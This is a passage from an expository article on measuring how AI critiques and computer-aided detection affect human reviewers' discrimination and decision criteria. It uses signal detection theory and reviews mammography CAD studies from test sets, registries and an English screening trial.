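where H is how often the person takes right advice after a wrong first verdict, and F is how often they take wrong advice after a right one. With the strong aid this gives 73 per cent, and a reviewer who always took the advice would reach 80. With the weak aid it gives 66 per cent, and a reviewer who ignored the advice would do better, at 70. The criterion in this model is a readiness to take advice. It is easy to confuse with a readiness to flag, but someone who takes more advice will flag less if the advice is mostly to pass.

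RAIR and RSR have a similar weakness when the task is review, because each combines responses to alerts with responses to silence. In the example, the reviewers corrected 16 of 24 missed flaws after a true alert, but none of their 24 false alarms when the aid was rightly silent. The RAIR of 33 per cent averages these two results. Reporting the ratios separately for alerts and silence would show that the reviewers corrected their errors only after alerts.

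The two ratios can also move in opposite directions, which suggests a change in people's readiness to switch. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), RAIR was higher when explanations included examples than when they only pointed to features of the item, but RSR was lower with examples than with no explanation. The confidence intervals were wide, from 0.3 to 32.9 per cent for the first difference and 1.0 to 24.6 per cent for the second.

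Composite scores hide this kind of trade-off because, if the AI is usually right, following it more often is enough to raise the score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised "appropriate reliance" by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 per cent) as without (40.0 per cent), and the effect of explanations on following advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

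The word "over-reliance" therefore needs a definition whenever it is used. In the strong-aid example, it could mean the 55 per cent error rate when the aid is wrong, or the 25-point increase in that rate over the unaided group. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the word only for correct first verdicts that people abandon after wrong advice, which in the example would be 10 out of 28, or 36 per cent.

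Asking reviewers for a first verdict before they see the critique can also change how they respond to it. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which making an initial decision led people to think harder and rely less on bad advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for an initial decision, so much of the published evidence may understate over-reliance in workplaces where reviewers see the critique from the start. Some reviewers will also change their minds simply because they look at the item twice. A study can measure both effects by asking a random half of the aided reviewers for a first verdict and having another group review everything twice without advice.

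Schemmer and colleagues also exclude cases where the first verdict and the advice are both wrong but the final verdict is right, which they regard as collaboration rather than reliance. Such cases could matter a good deal with written critiques, because a reviewer who checks a mistaken objection can find a real flaw in the same paragraph.

### Traps in calculating d′ and c

The log-linear correction is the usual one for hit or false-alarm rates of 0 or 100 per cent. Peh and colleagues give the corrected hit rate as (hits + 0.5) / (flawed items + 1) and the corrected false-alarm rate as (false alarms + 0.5) / (sound items + 1). The corrected d′ depends on the number of items. A reviewer who flags all of 10 flawed items and 2 of 10 sound ones has a corrected d′ of 2.44. With 100 items of each kind and the same percentages, it is 3.41. Groups should therefore judge equal numbers of items, and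 the correction should apply to every reviewer, including those without perfect scores.

Very short tests make individual scores almost useless. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed each of 801 people 12 pairs of faces. Nine pairs showed different people whom a commercial face recognition system would have wrongly matched, and three were true matches. Because each person judged so few pairs, the researchers pooled everyone's answers and estimated the margins of error by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the result on many random resamples of the data.

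Pooling reviewers' judgements can understate d′ when reviewers use different criteria. If two reviewers each have a d′ of 2, but one has a criterion of 1 and the other −1, their average hit rate is 74 per cent and their average false-alarm rate is 26 per cent, which gives a pooled d′ of only 1.28. A critique that only led both reviewers to adopt the same criterion would raise the pooled d′ to 2, even though neither had become better at detecting flaws. It is safer to calculate d′ for each reviewer and then average, or to fit a statistical model that gives each reviewer a separate criterion.

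The face study also shows how c can change while reviewers' behaviour stays the same. Its wrongly matched pairs came from three security settings, and the two people looked most alike at the strictest setting. Counting "same person" as the positive answer, c fell from 0.46 at the loosest setting to 0.18 at the strictest, and d′ fell from 1.81 to 1.24. Reviewers saw all the pairs in random order, and all three calculations use the same 67 per cent hit rate on true matches, so the line between "same" and "different" need not have moved. Because c is the distance between that line and the midpoint of the two curves, it changes when one curve moves closer to the other. Edakoth and colleagues instead interpret the change in c as a less conservative criterion.

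The sign of the criterion, c, also depends on which answer counts as positive. If flagging a wrong match is the positive answer, as it would be in a study of review, the same values become −0.46 and −0.18. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) measure when language models decide to act. They caution that a criterion estimated from yes-or-no labels depends on the mix of examples and can't be compared across tests. Comparisons of c are safest when both groups judge the same items.

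Another trap comes from curves of unequal width. Flawed items often vary more than sound ones, because some flaws are glaring and others nearly invisible. The single-point formula for d′ then gives different answers at different criteria. Suppose a reviewer's rates follow the line

z(hit rate) = 1.2 + 0.8 × z(false-alarm rate)

d′ is 1.46 at a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent and 1.25 at 40 per cent. In a study that compared these two points, discrimination would appear to have got worse, although the reviewer had only moved along one ROC curve.

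Confidence ratings can reveal the problem. Edakoth and colleagues used a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain" that the faces belonged to different people to "absolutely certain" that they belonged to the same person. Cutting the scale at each of its six internal boundaries gives six pairs of rates. If the curves are normal, the z scores of these pairs fall on a straight line with intercept I and slope S, and

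AUC = Φ(I / √(1 + S²))

where Φ, the inverse of z, turns a z score back into a proportion. A slope of 1 means equal widths. In the example the AUC is 0.83 wherever the reviewer draws the line.

An analysis that ignores differences among reviewers or items will usually make an aid's effect look more certain than it is. If 100 reviewers each judge the same 20 items, a study has 2,000 verdicts but only 20 items, and a few unusual flaws could decide the result. Radiologists address this with multi-reader, multi-case studies, whose analysis treats both readers and cases as samples from larger populations. Jain and colleagues used mixed-effects regression for their fact-checking data, with a separate baseline for each example in some analyses, so that several ratings of one sentence did not count as independent evidence.

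### Crediting only the right flaw

A reviewer may reject a flawed proof because of a step that is sound, and ordinary scoring counts this as a hit. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) built five datasets of correct and flawed solutions in which experts marked the errors, so researchers could score the verdict and the reason separately. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error. These models date from 2024 and 2025, but the scoring problem applies to any reviewer.

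The hardest items were arguments that reached the right verdict on a computer program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified what was wrong with 40 per cent of them, compared with 26 per cent for the human expert baseline. People who grade reviewers' explanations may therefore struggle to notice when a reviewer reaches a correct verdict for a bad reason. Recchia and colleagues used a Claude model to decide whether two descriptions referred to the same error, and acknowledge that it may favour certain styles of explanation.

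Stricter scoring also changes what d′ means. Someone who flags half of all items at random will almost never name the right flaw, so their strict hit rate will be near zero while their false-alarm rate is 50 per cent. Their d′ will then be far below 0, the value that guessing normally gives. Reporting the ordinary d′ alongside the share of hits for which the reviewer gave the right reason is clearer.

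### When a "false alarm" is a real flaw

All these measures rely on the assumption that researchers know which items are flawed. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) show how badly this assumption can fail. They altered one fact in the source passages for a question, asked AI models to answer from the altered passages, and had AI judges check the answers against the originals. The researchers' labels recorded only whether an answer repeated the planted falsehood, but the judges could flag any factual error.

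The researchers examined 25 flags scored as false alarms under the labels. None was clearly a false alarm: 22 pointed to other real errors, 2 exposed mistakes in the labels, and 1 was unclear. One answer avoided the planted falsehood but attributed an accounting rule to the US securities regulator, when the source attributed it to a different body.

None of the 25 cases checked was a genuine false alarm, but the true share could still be as high as about 12 per cent. The sample was also chosen to cover different kinds of answers, and only one person adjudicated it. Most of the apparent false alarms in the full study concerned answers that refused the question or reported conflicting evidence, which may have little in common with a finished report or program. So the check doesn't show that AI judges rarely raise false alarms, though it does show that labelling only one planted error is a poor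 way to test a reviewer who looks for all errors.

When a test set contains unlabelled flaws, reviewers who catch more of them are scored as making more false alarms. Suppose critiques raise the true hit rate from 70 to 90 per cent and leave the true false-alarm rate at 10 per cent. If 20 of every 100 items labelled sound are actually flawed, the measured false-alarm rate will be 22 per cent without critiques and 26 per cent with them. Critiques will appear to cause false alarms, and the measured gain in d′ will be 0.63 instead of the true 0.76.

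Researchers know exactly where planted flaws are, but these flaws may be unlike natural errors and may be too easy for the aid to catch. In simulations by Peh and colleagues, a current model corrected every error in a draft when it also had the source. If an aid misses none of the planted flaws, researchers cannot use them to measure errors of omission. Peh and colleagues insert errors into drafts with code, partly because the model they used refused to state falsehoods on request.

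Expert labels cover natural errors, but experts miss things and disagree. In Recchia and colleagues' study, the human expert baseline matched the reference description of the error only 34 per cent of the time on medical solutions chosen to be difficult, compared with 80 per cent for the best model. The reference labels drew on several clinicians, which is better than relying on one, but if an aided reviewer finds errors that those experts missed, those findings will count as mistakes.

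Experts can reduce this problem by examining disputed flags without knowing which group raised them. They should also examine a random sample of items that nobody flagged, because checking only the flags cannot reveal flaws that everyone missed. Selvam and Ghosh checked 31 such items and found no missed errors, which is still consistent with a miss rate of up to about 10 per cent.

Later outcomes, such as a cancer that appears after a clear scan or a bug that crashes a program, don't depend on expert opinion. But they take time to appear, and many flaws never cause a visible failure. The review can also change the outcome. If a programmer removes a bug that a reviewer flagged, nobody will see the crash that would have proved the reviewer right.

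### A design that separates the two explanations

Comparing groups at the same false-alarm rate shows how much of the benefit comes from better discrimination. With the strong aid in the invented study, the hit rate rose from 70 to 84 per cent and the false-alarm rate from 30 to 38 per cent. At that higher false-alarm rate, an unaided reviewer with a d′ of 1.05 would catch 77 per cent of the flaws. About 7 points of the 14-point gain therefore come from flagging more readily, and the other 7 from better discrimination. The weak aid raised the hit rate from 70 to 78 per cent, but an unaided reviewer with the same false-alarm rate as the weak-aid group would have caught 83 per cent.

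The figures of 77 and 83 per cent assume that the curves are equally wide. Researchers can replace this assumption with data by adding a third group of reviewers, who get no critiques but are told to be stricter and flag anything doubtful. If this group catches as many flaws as the critique group at the same false-alarm rate, the critiques did no more than the instruction could. Since a single instruction is unlikely to match the critique group's false-alarm rate exactly, the researchers could test several levels of strictness, or collect confidence ratings and read the hit rate at that false-alarm rate off the resulting curve.

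Accuracy can rise because reviewers discriminate better or because their criterion shifts, so accuracy alone can't show whether critiques improve discrimination. Dong and colleagues shifted the internal activations of copies of language models toward acting, then trained the original models to imitate those copies. The trained models became more likely to act, with no significant change in sensitivity. Their accuracy rose on tests where they had acted too rarely and fell on tests where they had acted too often.

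The study must also include sound items, and the critic must be free to criticise them as it would in normal use. If researchers show critiques only of flawed work, or remove bad critiques beforehand, reviewers can infer that an item is flawed just because it has a critique. Another useful group would see critiques written for different items. These could not help reviewers find flaws, so any rise in the group's flagging would come from the mere presence of an objection.

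The prevalence of flaws should also be realistic, because an alert is more likely to be false when flaws are rare. Reviewers who learn to trust alerts on a batch in which half the items are flawed may behave quite differently when only 5 per cent are.

A study with a realistically low rate of flaws needs more judgments to measure discrimination precisely. For one unaided reviewer who judges 400 items, the standard error of d′ is about 0.13 if half the items are flawed. If only 20 are flawed, it is about 0.30, which is larger than the strong aid's improvement of 0.25. Researchers can recruit more reviewers, but 20 flaws are still a small sample of the ways work can go wrong. One compromise is to measure discrimination on a batch with many flaws, then run a larger batch with the normal rate of flaws to see where reviewers set their criterion.

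## Mammography aids in test sets and in screening registries

Researchers have studied computer-aided detection (CAD) both on small test sets of mammograms with a high proportion of cancers and in routine screening, where about 5 women in 1,000 have cancer. In test sets and closely monitored clinics, radiologists usually found more cancers with CAD, sometimes with few extra false alarms. Registries of ordinary American clinics, however, show no clear gain in cancers found and, in the early years, many more false alarms.

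### How CAD marked a mammogram

R2 Technology's ImageChecker was the first system on the American market, in 1998. *Computer-aided diagnosis becomes a reality in mammography* (Hardin, 1999) describes how it worked. A laser scanner digitised the film, and software built around a neural network searched the image for microcalcifications and masses. Microcalcifications are specks of calcium that show up as bright points, and the computer drew a triangle where three or more lay within about 2.5 millimetres of each other. Masses are larger bright patches, more likely to be cancer if spokes radiate from them, and the computer marked them with an asterisk if their features passed a set threshold. The marks showed the type of finding but not how suspicious it was.

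Most CAD marks were false. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) estimate that CAD made an average of two to four false marks per woman. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes a test set in which the software marked the mammograms of 82 per cent of the women without cancer. With so many false marks, a mark could help only by drawing the radiologist's eye to a particular spot.

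The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the system for use in a fixed order, in which the radiologist first reads the film in the usual way, then switches on the marks and looks again at the marked areas (FDA announcement, 1998). The FDA's approval record, *Premarket Approval (PMA)*, gives the purpose as "minimizing observational oversights". The review *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* adds that radiologists must not drop their own finding because the software did not mark it.

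CAD spread slowly until 2002, when Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying more for it. Lehman and colleagues report that radiologists used it for under 5 per cent of screening mammograms in 2001 and for 74 per cent of those in the Medicare population by 2008.

### What the test sets found

The FDA announced that ImageChecker had raised radiologists' detection from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88. The manufacturer ran the studies, which used more than 40,000 mammograms. The agency estimated that radiologists overlook visible signs in half of the 20 cancers in 100 that they miss, and that the other half look benign. The gain of nearly 8 is about what one would expect if the software marked most of the ten overlooked cancers and the radiologist acted on every one of those marks.

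Much of the early evidence measured the potential of computer-aided detection (CAD). Burhenne and colleagues (2000), in *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography*, examined how many missed cancers the software could mark and whether it raised the recall rate, the share of screened women called back for further tests. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* reports that, in a retrospective study from that year, radiologists had missed 21 per cent of cancers and CAD could have cut those misses by 77 per cent. That estimated reduction assumes that radiologists would believe the correct marks they saw.

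The trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging reported on an experiment that Robert Nishikawa of the University of Chicago presented in 2006. Eight radiologists graded 300 cases, looked at the aid's marks and graded the cases again. They dismissed 70 per cent of the correct marks. If radiologists dismissed the same share on overlooked cancers, the promised gain of 8 cancers in 100 would shrink to 2 or 3.

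Radiologists also had to dismiss most marks. In a clinical study by Freer and Ulissey, they rejected 97.4 per cent of all marks, nearly all of which must have been false. Accepting 30 per cent of true marks and 2.6 per cent of false ones gives a d′ of about 1.4. This estimate is rough because the two percentages come from different readers and cases, but it suggests that telling true marks from false ones was harder than reading the mammogram, for which d′ in American practice was above 2.

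Some test-set studies measured hits and false alarms in the same readers, so d′ and c can be calculated with and without CAD. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds after a mammogram was judged clear. For these, the radiologists read that earlier mammogram. Two later studies supported applications for FDA approval of newer software, and the consultancy Innolitics summarises them in *M-VU ALGORITHM ENGINE* and *PARASCRIPT ACCUDETECT 6.1.0*.

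| Test set | Hit rate, without → with CAD | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers, 19 readers | 32% → 42% | 17% → 24% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.71 → 0.45 |
| M-Vu, 21 readers | 87% → 90% | 35% → 38% | 1.49 → 1.60 | −0.36 → −0.49 |
| AccuDetect, 12 readers | 92% → 93% | 35% → 30% | 1.80 → 2.04 | −0.50 → −0.49 |

On the interval cancers, CAD lowered the radiologists' criterion for recall but barely changed their discrimination. All 19 radiologists recalled more women, and 17 of them found more cancers. Reported alone, the 31 per cent rise in hits would have looked like an improvement in performance. With M-Vu, the criterion and discrimination both changed a little. With AccuDetect, the gain came from better discrimination, and the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.914 to 0.930. AccuDetect also made fewer false marks than the older systems, about 1.7 per set of four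 images.

These last two results show that CAD marks can improve discrimination. But even without CAD, the readers recalled about a third of the healthy women, whereas American clinics recall about a tenth. About half of the M-Vu cases had cancer, and a false positive in a test set doesn't lead to a needless biopsy, so the readers had good reason to use a low criterion for recall. Lehman and colleagues also cite a large 2014 reader study of digital mammograms from an earlier screening trial, in which CAD made no difference to radiologists' interpretations.

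The approval study of a competing product, Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK*, measured the two rates on separate sets of mammograms. The software marked lesions that warranted action on 23 per cent of earlier mammograms that radiologists had read as negative. In the other set, ten radiologists recalled 15.1 per cent of cases without the marks and 18.1 per cent with them. The first result describes only the software, so it can't be combined with the second to calculate the readers' d′. The rise of 3 percentage points in recalls was close to the rise at seven American clinics that adopted a similar product.

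### Reading first, then looking at the marks

In sequential-reading studies of CAD in working clinics, the radiologist records a verdict without CAD, looks at the marks and records a second verdict on the same woman. *Screening Mammography with Computer-aided Detection* (Freer and Ulissey, 2001) reports such a study of 12,860 women at a community breast centre. The radiologists found 41 cancers alone and 49 after seeing the marks, an increase of 19.5 per cent. The recall rate rose from 6.5 to 7.7 per cent, and the share of biopsies that found cancer stayed at 38 per cent.

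Those percentages imply about 154 extra recalls for 8 extra cancers, or about 19 per cancer. About 5 per cent of the extra recalls were cancers, the same yield as the original recalls. A lower criterion alone would normally give a worse yield, because the added cases would be less suspicious.

Calculating d′ requires the number of cancers that both the radiologist and the software missed, which this design does not measure. If there were ten, the hit rate rises from 69 to 83 per cent, the false-alarm rate from 6.2 to 7.4 per cent, and d′ from 2.05 to 2.41, while c falls from 0.51 to 0.25. A radiologist who simply accepted the higher false-alarm rate would have found about 2 more cancers rather than 8. If these figures are taken at face value, most of the gain came from better discrimination.

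The problem with this design is that the marks can only add recalls. The rules forbid radiologists from dropping a finding because it was not marked, so any woman they decided to recall at the first reading stays recalled. The numbers of cancers found and of false alarms can therefore rise or stay the same, but never fall. Even randomly placed marks would probably lead radiologists to an occasional extra cancer, because they make them look again.

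The first reading may also poorly represent how radiologists read without CAD. A radiologist who knows that CAD marks will follow may search less carefully, and any cancer missed for that reason counts as a benefit of CAD if a mark then leads the radiologist to it. In everyday use, radiologists may look at the marks first or take an unmarked film as reassurance. A study that records the first verdict before showing the marks cannot detect any harm from these habits.

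Levman (2013), in *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, defends the design because it compares the same mammograms with and without the marks. He lists about a dozen such studies, including Morton, Whaley and colleagues' *Screening mammograms* (2006), which covered 21,349 mammograms. Matching removes differences between groups of women, but the design still lacks a comparison with a radiologist who reads the same mammograms without expecting any help.

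### Seven clinics that adopted CAD

In 2007 Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that avoided this problem by following clinics before and after they adopted CAD. They linked screening records from 43 facilities in three states to cancer registries. The records covered 429,345 mammograms of 222,135 women from 1998 to 2002. Seven of the facilities adopted ImageChecker during that time and used it to read 31,186 mammograms. The researchers counted a cancer as a hit if the radiologist had called for further evaluation, and as a miss if the mammogram was negative but a diagnosis followed within a year.

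At the seven facilities, the recall rate rose from 10.1 to 13.2 per cent, and the biopsy rate rose by a fifth. Specificity fell from 90.2 to 87.2 per cent, so the false-alarm rate rose from 9.8 to 12.8 per cent. The hit rate rose from 80.4 to 84.0 per cent, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.32). Radiologists found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before and 4.20 after.

| Facilities | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
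|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven adopters, before CAD | 80.4% | 9.8% | 2.15 | 0.22 |
| Seven adopters, with CAD | 84.0% | 12.8% | 2.13 | 0.07 |
| 36 that never adopted CAD | 83.7% | 10.8% | 2.22 | 0.13 |

The radiologists' discrimination hardly changed with CAD, but their criterion shifted toward recalling more women. On their pre-CAD ROC curve, a false-alarm rate of 12.8 per cent corresponds to a hit rate of 84.4 per cent, so they could have reached the 84.0 per cent they achieved with CAD by lowering their threshold for recall.

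Only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer, so these figures are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the hit rate runs from 77 to 89 per cent, which corresponds to a d′ of 1.9 to 2.4. If we treat each mammogram as independent, d′ could have fallen by as much as 0.29 or risen by as much as 0.25, and c could have fallen by between 0.01 and 0.28. The rise in false alarms is far more certain because it rests on more than 30,000 women. Fenton and colleagues estimated that measuring the effect on the hit rate well would take about 750,000 mammograms.

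They also estimated that CAD led to 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer found. This estimate assumes that the uncertain rise in the hit rate was real. The raw detection rates imply more than 500 extra recalls per additional cancer, compared with 19 in Freer and Ulissey's clinic.

Critics soon objected that only seven centres used CAD, that radiologists used it on only 7 per cent of the mammograms, and that different radiologists read with and without it (Yee, 2011, *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*). The last objection largely does not apply to the comparison within the seven facilities, because their patients and radiologists had similar characteristics before and after the change. A return to the average cannot fully explain the rise in recall, because the adopters started with a lower recall rate than the other 36 facilities but ended with a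 higher one.

A learning period does not explain the false alarms either. When the researchers left out each facility's first three months with CAD, the drop in specificity became slightly larger.

### Why the ROC model found lower accuracy

Fenton and colleagues concluded that CAD made radiologists less accurate. In their adjusted ROC model, the area under the curve was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it (p = 0.005), although the before-and-after figures show no loss of discrimination.

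The model instead compared the CAD mammograms with all the others, most of which came from facilities that never adopted CAD, and adjusted for differences in patients, radiologists and facilities. The facilities that never adopted CAD had a slightly higher d′, so including them makes CAD look slightly worse. The objection about different radiologists also applies most strongly to this comparison.

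But the comparison group can't account for much of the gap. The researchers also estimated odds ratios for the decision to recall or not, using the same mammograms and similar adjustments. Among women with cancer, the odds of a recall were 1.46 times as high with CAD as without it. Among women without cancer, the odds of a clear result were 0.68 times as high, so the odds of a recall were 1.47 times as high. CAD seems to have raised the odds of a recall by about the same factor in both groups, which is what a change in the radiologists' criterion alone would do.

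The remaining difference is that the ROC model used the radiologists' graded assessments, while the odds ratios treat all recalls alike. The assessments run from "negative" to "highly suggestive of malignancy" and include a category for women who need more images. If CAD led radiologists to request more images of a cancer they would otherwise have called suspicious, the cancer would rank lower and the area under the ROC curve would shrink, even though the woman was recalled either way. Whether this happened is unknown. The recall decisions give good evidence of a lower criterion but no evidence of better discrimination. The case for worse discrimination depends on the graded model.

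### Early cancers and uncounted cancers

Defenders of CAD pointed to the kind of cancers it found. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts, often shows up as calcifications, which CAD is good at marking. At Fenton's seven facilities, DCIS detection rose by 34 per cent, from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms, while invasive cancer detection fell by 12 per cent, from 2.98 to 2.63. Neither change was statistically significant on its own. Levman reads them as a useful shift toward earlier, more treatable disease. Fenton and colleagues allowed for that reading but noted that DCIS develops more slowly than invasive cancer, so finding more of it may save few lives.

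The shift toward DCIS also inflates the hit rate. DCIS rarely causes symptoms within a year, so most cases enter a registry because a radiologist found them. The published rates imply that radiologists caught 99 of 112 cases of DCIS before CAD and 49 of 53 with it, and 253 of 326 invasive cancers before and 82 of 103 with it. For invasive cancers alone, the hit rate rose by only 2 points, from 77.6 to 79.6 per cent, and d′ fell from 2.05 to 1.96. The larger share of DCIS accounts for about 1 point of the overall 3.6-point rise.

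Levman's subtler objection is that registries understate what CAD adds. In his example, a centre finds 800 cancers a year, and another 200 are diagnosed within a year of a clear mammogram. Its hit rate is therefore 80 per cent. CAD then finds 100 more cancers that would otherwise have gone undetected until the next screening round. The measured hit rate rises only to 900 out of 1,100, or 81.8 per cent. But those 100 cancers were also present in the year before CAD, when the registry counted the women as healthy, so the true hit rate that year was 800 out of 1,100, or 72.7 per cent. If the false-alarm rate did not change, the measured gain in d′ would be 0.07 and the true gain 0.30.

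This is a real flaw in the hit rate, and it also affects the d′ figures for the seven clinics. It does not affect the number of cancers found per 1,000 women, which Levman recommends as the safer measure for the first round of screening. That number rises by 12.5 per cent in his example, but it rose by about 1 per cent at the seven clinics. The study included too few cancers to rule out a rise of 12.5 per cent, but it provides no evidence of one that large.

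Later screening rounds are harder to interpret because a better method leaves fewer undetected cancers to find. Diagnostic Imaging's *CAD's role in breast screening shifts from quantity to quality* (2005) reported that some long-time users saw detection jump at first and then fall back to its old level. The detection rate can return to its old level even after a real improvement, in which case the cancers found later should be smaller or at an earlier stage.

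### Larger and longer studies

*Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (2011), by Fenton's group, covered more than 1.6 million film mammograms taken at 90 facilities between 1998 and 2006. Twenty-five of the facilities adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) and used it for an average of 27.5 months. Invasive cancers found with CAD were no smaller, no earlier in stage and no less likely to have spread to the lymph nodes than those found without it. MDedge, in *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy*, reports an odds ratio of 1.01 for finding any breast cancer.

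In the larger study, false alarms rose much less than in the earlier one. The odds ratio for specificity was 0.87 (95 per cent interval 0.85 to 0.89), which would raise a clinic's false-alarm rate from 10 per cent to about 11.3 per cent. The odds of recall for a woman with cancer were 1.06 times as high with CAD, but the interval of 0.84 to 1.33 is consistent with either a fall or a useful rise. For invasive cancer the ratio was 0.96. The study again found more recalls among healthy women and no sign of better discrimination.

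Several specialists Yee interviewed blamed old technology. Michael Linver, a radiologist in New Mexico, pointed out that the data were five to thirteen years old and said CAD had improved greatly since. Bonnie Rush, a breast-imaging consultant, said newer software made fewer false marks, but added that radiologists who look at the marks before the images may order needless biopsies whatever software they use. Fenton and colleagues acknowledged that scanning a film before CAD analysis can add noise, but cited small studies in which CAD had similar effects on film and digital images.

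Yee cites a 2004 study by David Gur of the University of Pittsburgh, who compared recall and detection rates before and after CAD was introduced and found no significant change in either. In such a clinic the marks may have had little influence on decisions. The most favourable result came from Matthew Gromet, a radiologist in North Carolina, who reviewed 231,221 mammograms in 2008. According to Levman, the hit rate was 9 percentage points higher with CAD than for a single reader, and Yee describes the rise in recalls as small. Some of the mammograms had two human readers, which Levman argues makes the comparison fairer because the second reader finds cancers in women whom the registry would otherwise count as healthy.

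Paul Taylor and Henry Potts pooled ten studies of CAD in the same year. According to Lehman and colleagues' summary, CAD significantly raised the recall rate but did not significantly improve cancer detection. The average suggests that CAD lowered readers' criterion for recall, but it combines sequential readings, in which CAD can only add detections, with comparisons between periods or groups, in which detections can rise or fall.

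Fenton's group found a similar trade-off in a later study of older women on Medicare. Diagnostic Imaging reported that CAD was associated with 17 per cent more diagnoses of DCIS and 6 per cent more of early-stage invasive cancer, but also with 19 per cent more follow-up imaging and 10 per cent more biopsies. The rise in early invasive cancers is the best registry evidence that CAD helped find disease that matters, although a lower criterion would also produce more diagnoses and more testing.

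### Digital mammograms and radiologists who read both ways

Lehman and colleagues answered several of the earlier objections. They used 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities. The radiologists read 495,818 of these with CAD and the rest without. They found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations both with and without CAD. Neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate differed clearly, and leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference.

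A separate analysis in the study covered the 107 radiologists who had read some mammograms with CAD and some without. This removes the objection that CAD users may have been weaker readers.

| Radiologists | CAD | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Without | 87.3% | 8.6% | 2.51 | 0.11 |
| All | With | 85.3% | 8.4% | 2.43 | 0.16 |
| The 107 who read both ways | Without | 89.6% | 10.4% | 2.52 | 0.00 |
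| The 107 who read both ways | With | 83.3% | 9.3% | 2.29 | 0.18 |

When these 107 radiologists used CAD, their odds of recalling a woman with cancer were 0.53 times what they were without it. The false-alarm rate barely changed, with an odds ratio for specificity of 1.02. Fenton's first study found a different pattern, and a simple shift in the opposite direction, towards recalling fewer women, doesn't explain these results. Such a shift would have lowered the false-alarm rate from 10.4 to about 6 per cent as the hit rate fell from 89.6 to 83.3 per cent. The false-alarm rate fell only to 9.3 per cent, so the radiologists discriminated worse with CAD.

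The study's ROC analysis gave a similar result. Among the 135 radiologists who had read at least one mammogram of a woman with cancer, the partial area under the curve was 0.84 with CAD and 0.88 without it (p = 0.0023). This measure covers only the range of false-alarm rates seen in practice.

One possible reason is that radiologists took the absence of a CAD mark as evidence that an area was normal. In a 2006 reader study by Stephen Taplin, cited by Lehman and colleagues and also reported by Patient Care Online, radiologists were less likely to recommend further evaluation when CAD left a visible lesion unmarked than when they worked without it. Wendie Berg of the University of Pittsburgh suspected something similar in practice. "We may be getting complacent as CAD has gotten better," she told Yee. She worried that radiologists no longer followed up subtle masses, which the software marks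 less reliably than calcifications.

Lehman and colleagues urge caution about the result for the 107 radiologists because it comes from a subgroup analysis. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.29 to 0.97, so the true loss may be very small. The median radiologist in this group used CAD for 93 per cent of examinations, and the readings without it probably included only about 230 women with cancer. The readings with and without CAD were also of different women, and radiologists may have used CAD more often when mammograms were hard to read. *Computer-Aided Detection May Not Improve Breast Cancer Screening* reports another objection from radiologists, that CAD was first developed for film. That may help explain why CAD failed to improve digital reading, but it does not justify the product that clinics were paying for.

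Computer-aided detection (CAD) was not assigned at random in the registry studies, unlike in a large English trial, so differences between women, clinics or years could explain the registry results.

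## Screening trials from early mammography aids to current AI

Most European screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, which finds more cancers than a single reader would but roughly doubles the work. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (Gilbert et al., 2008) reports an English trial that tested whether CAD could replace the second reader. The trial randomly assigned 31,057 women at three centres to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both, in the ratio 1:1:28. More than nine in ten women therefore had the same films read both ways, which removes the differences between women and clinics that confound the registry results.

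| | Cancers found | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Recall rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers | 199 of 227 | 87.7% | 2.6% | 3.4% | 3.10 | 0.39 |
| One reader with CAD | 198 of 227 | 87.2% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 3.00 | 0.37 |

The two methods found nearly the same number of cancers, but CAD led to about 5 more recalls per 1,000 women (p < 0.001). The 227 cancers appear to include only those that at least one method found. Cancers that both missed would be diagnosed later, so both hit rates are probably too high, though this matters less for comparing the two methods.

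An equivalence trial shows whether a new method is close enough to an established one to replace it. This one suggests that a clinic short of radiologists could replace the second reader with CAD and lose little. It can't show what CAD contributed, because no group had a single reader without CAD. CAD added 18 detections if a lone reader would have found 180 of the 227 cancers, but neither CAD nor the second radiologist added any if a lone reader would have found 198. Gilbert and colleagues' suggestion that CAD could improve single reading therefore depends on earlier evidence that one reader finds fewer cancers than two.

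### More cancers at the same false-alarm rate

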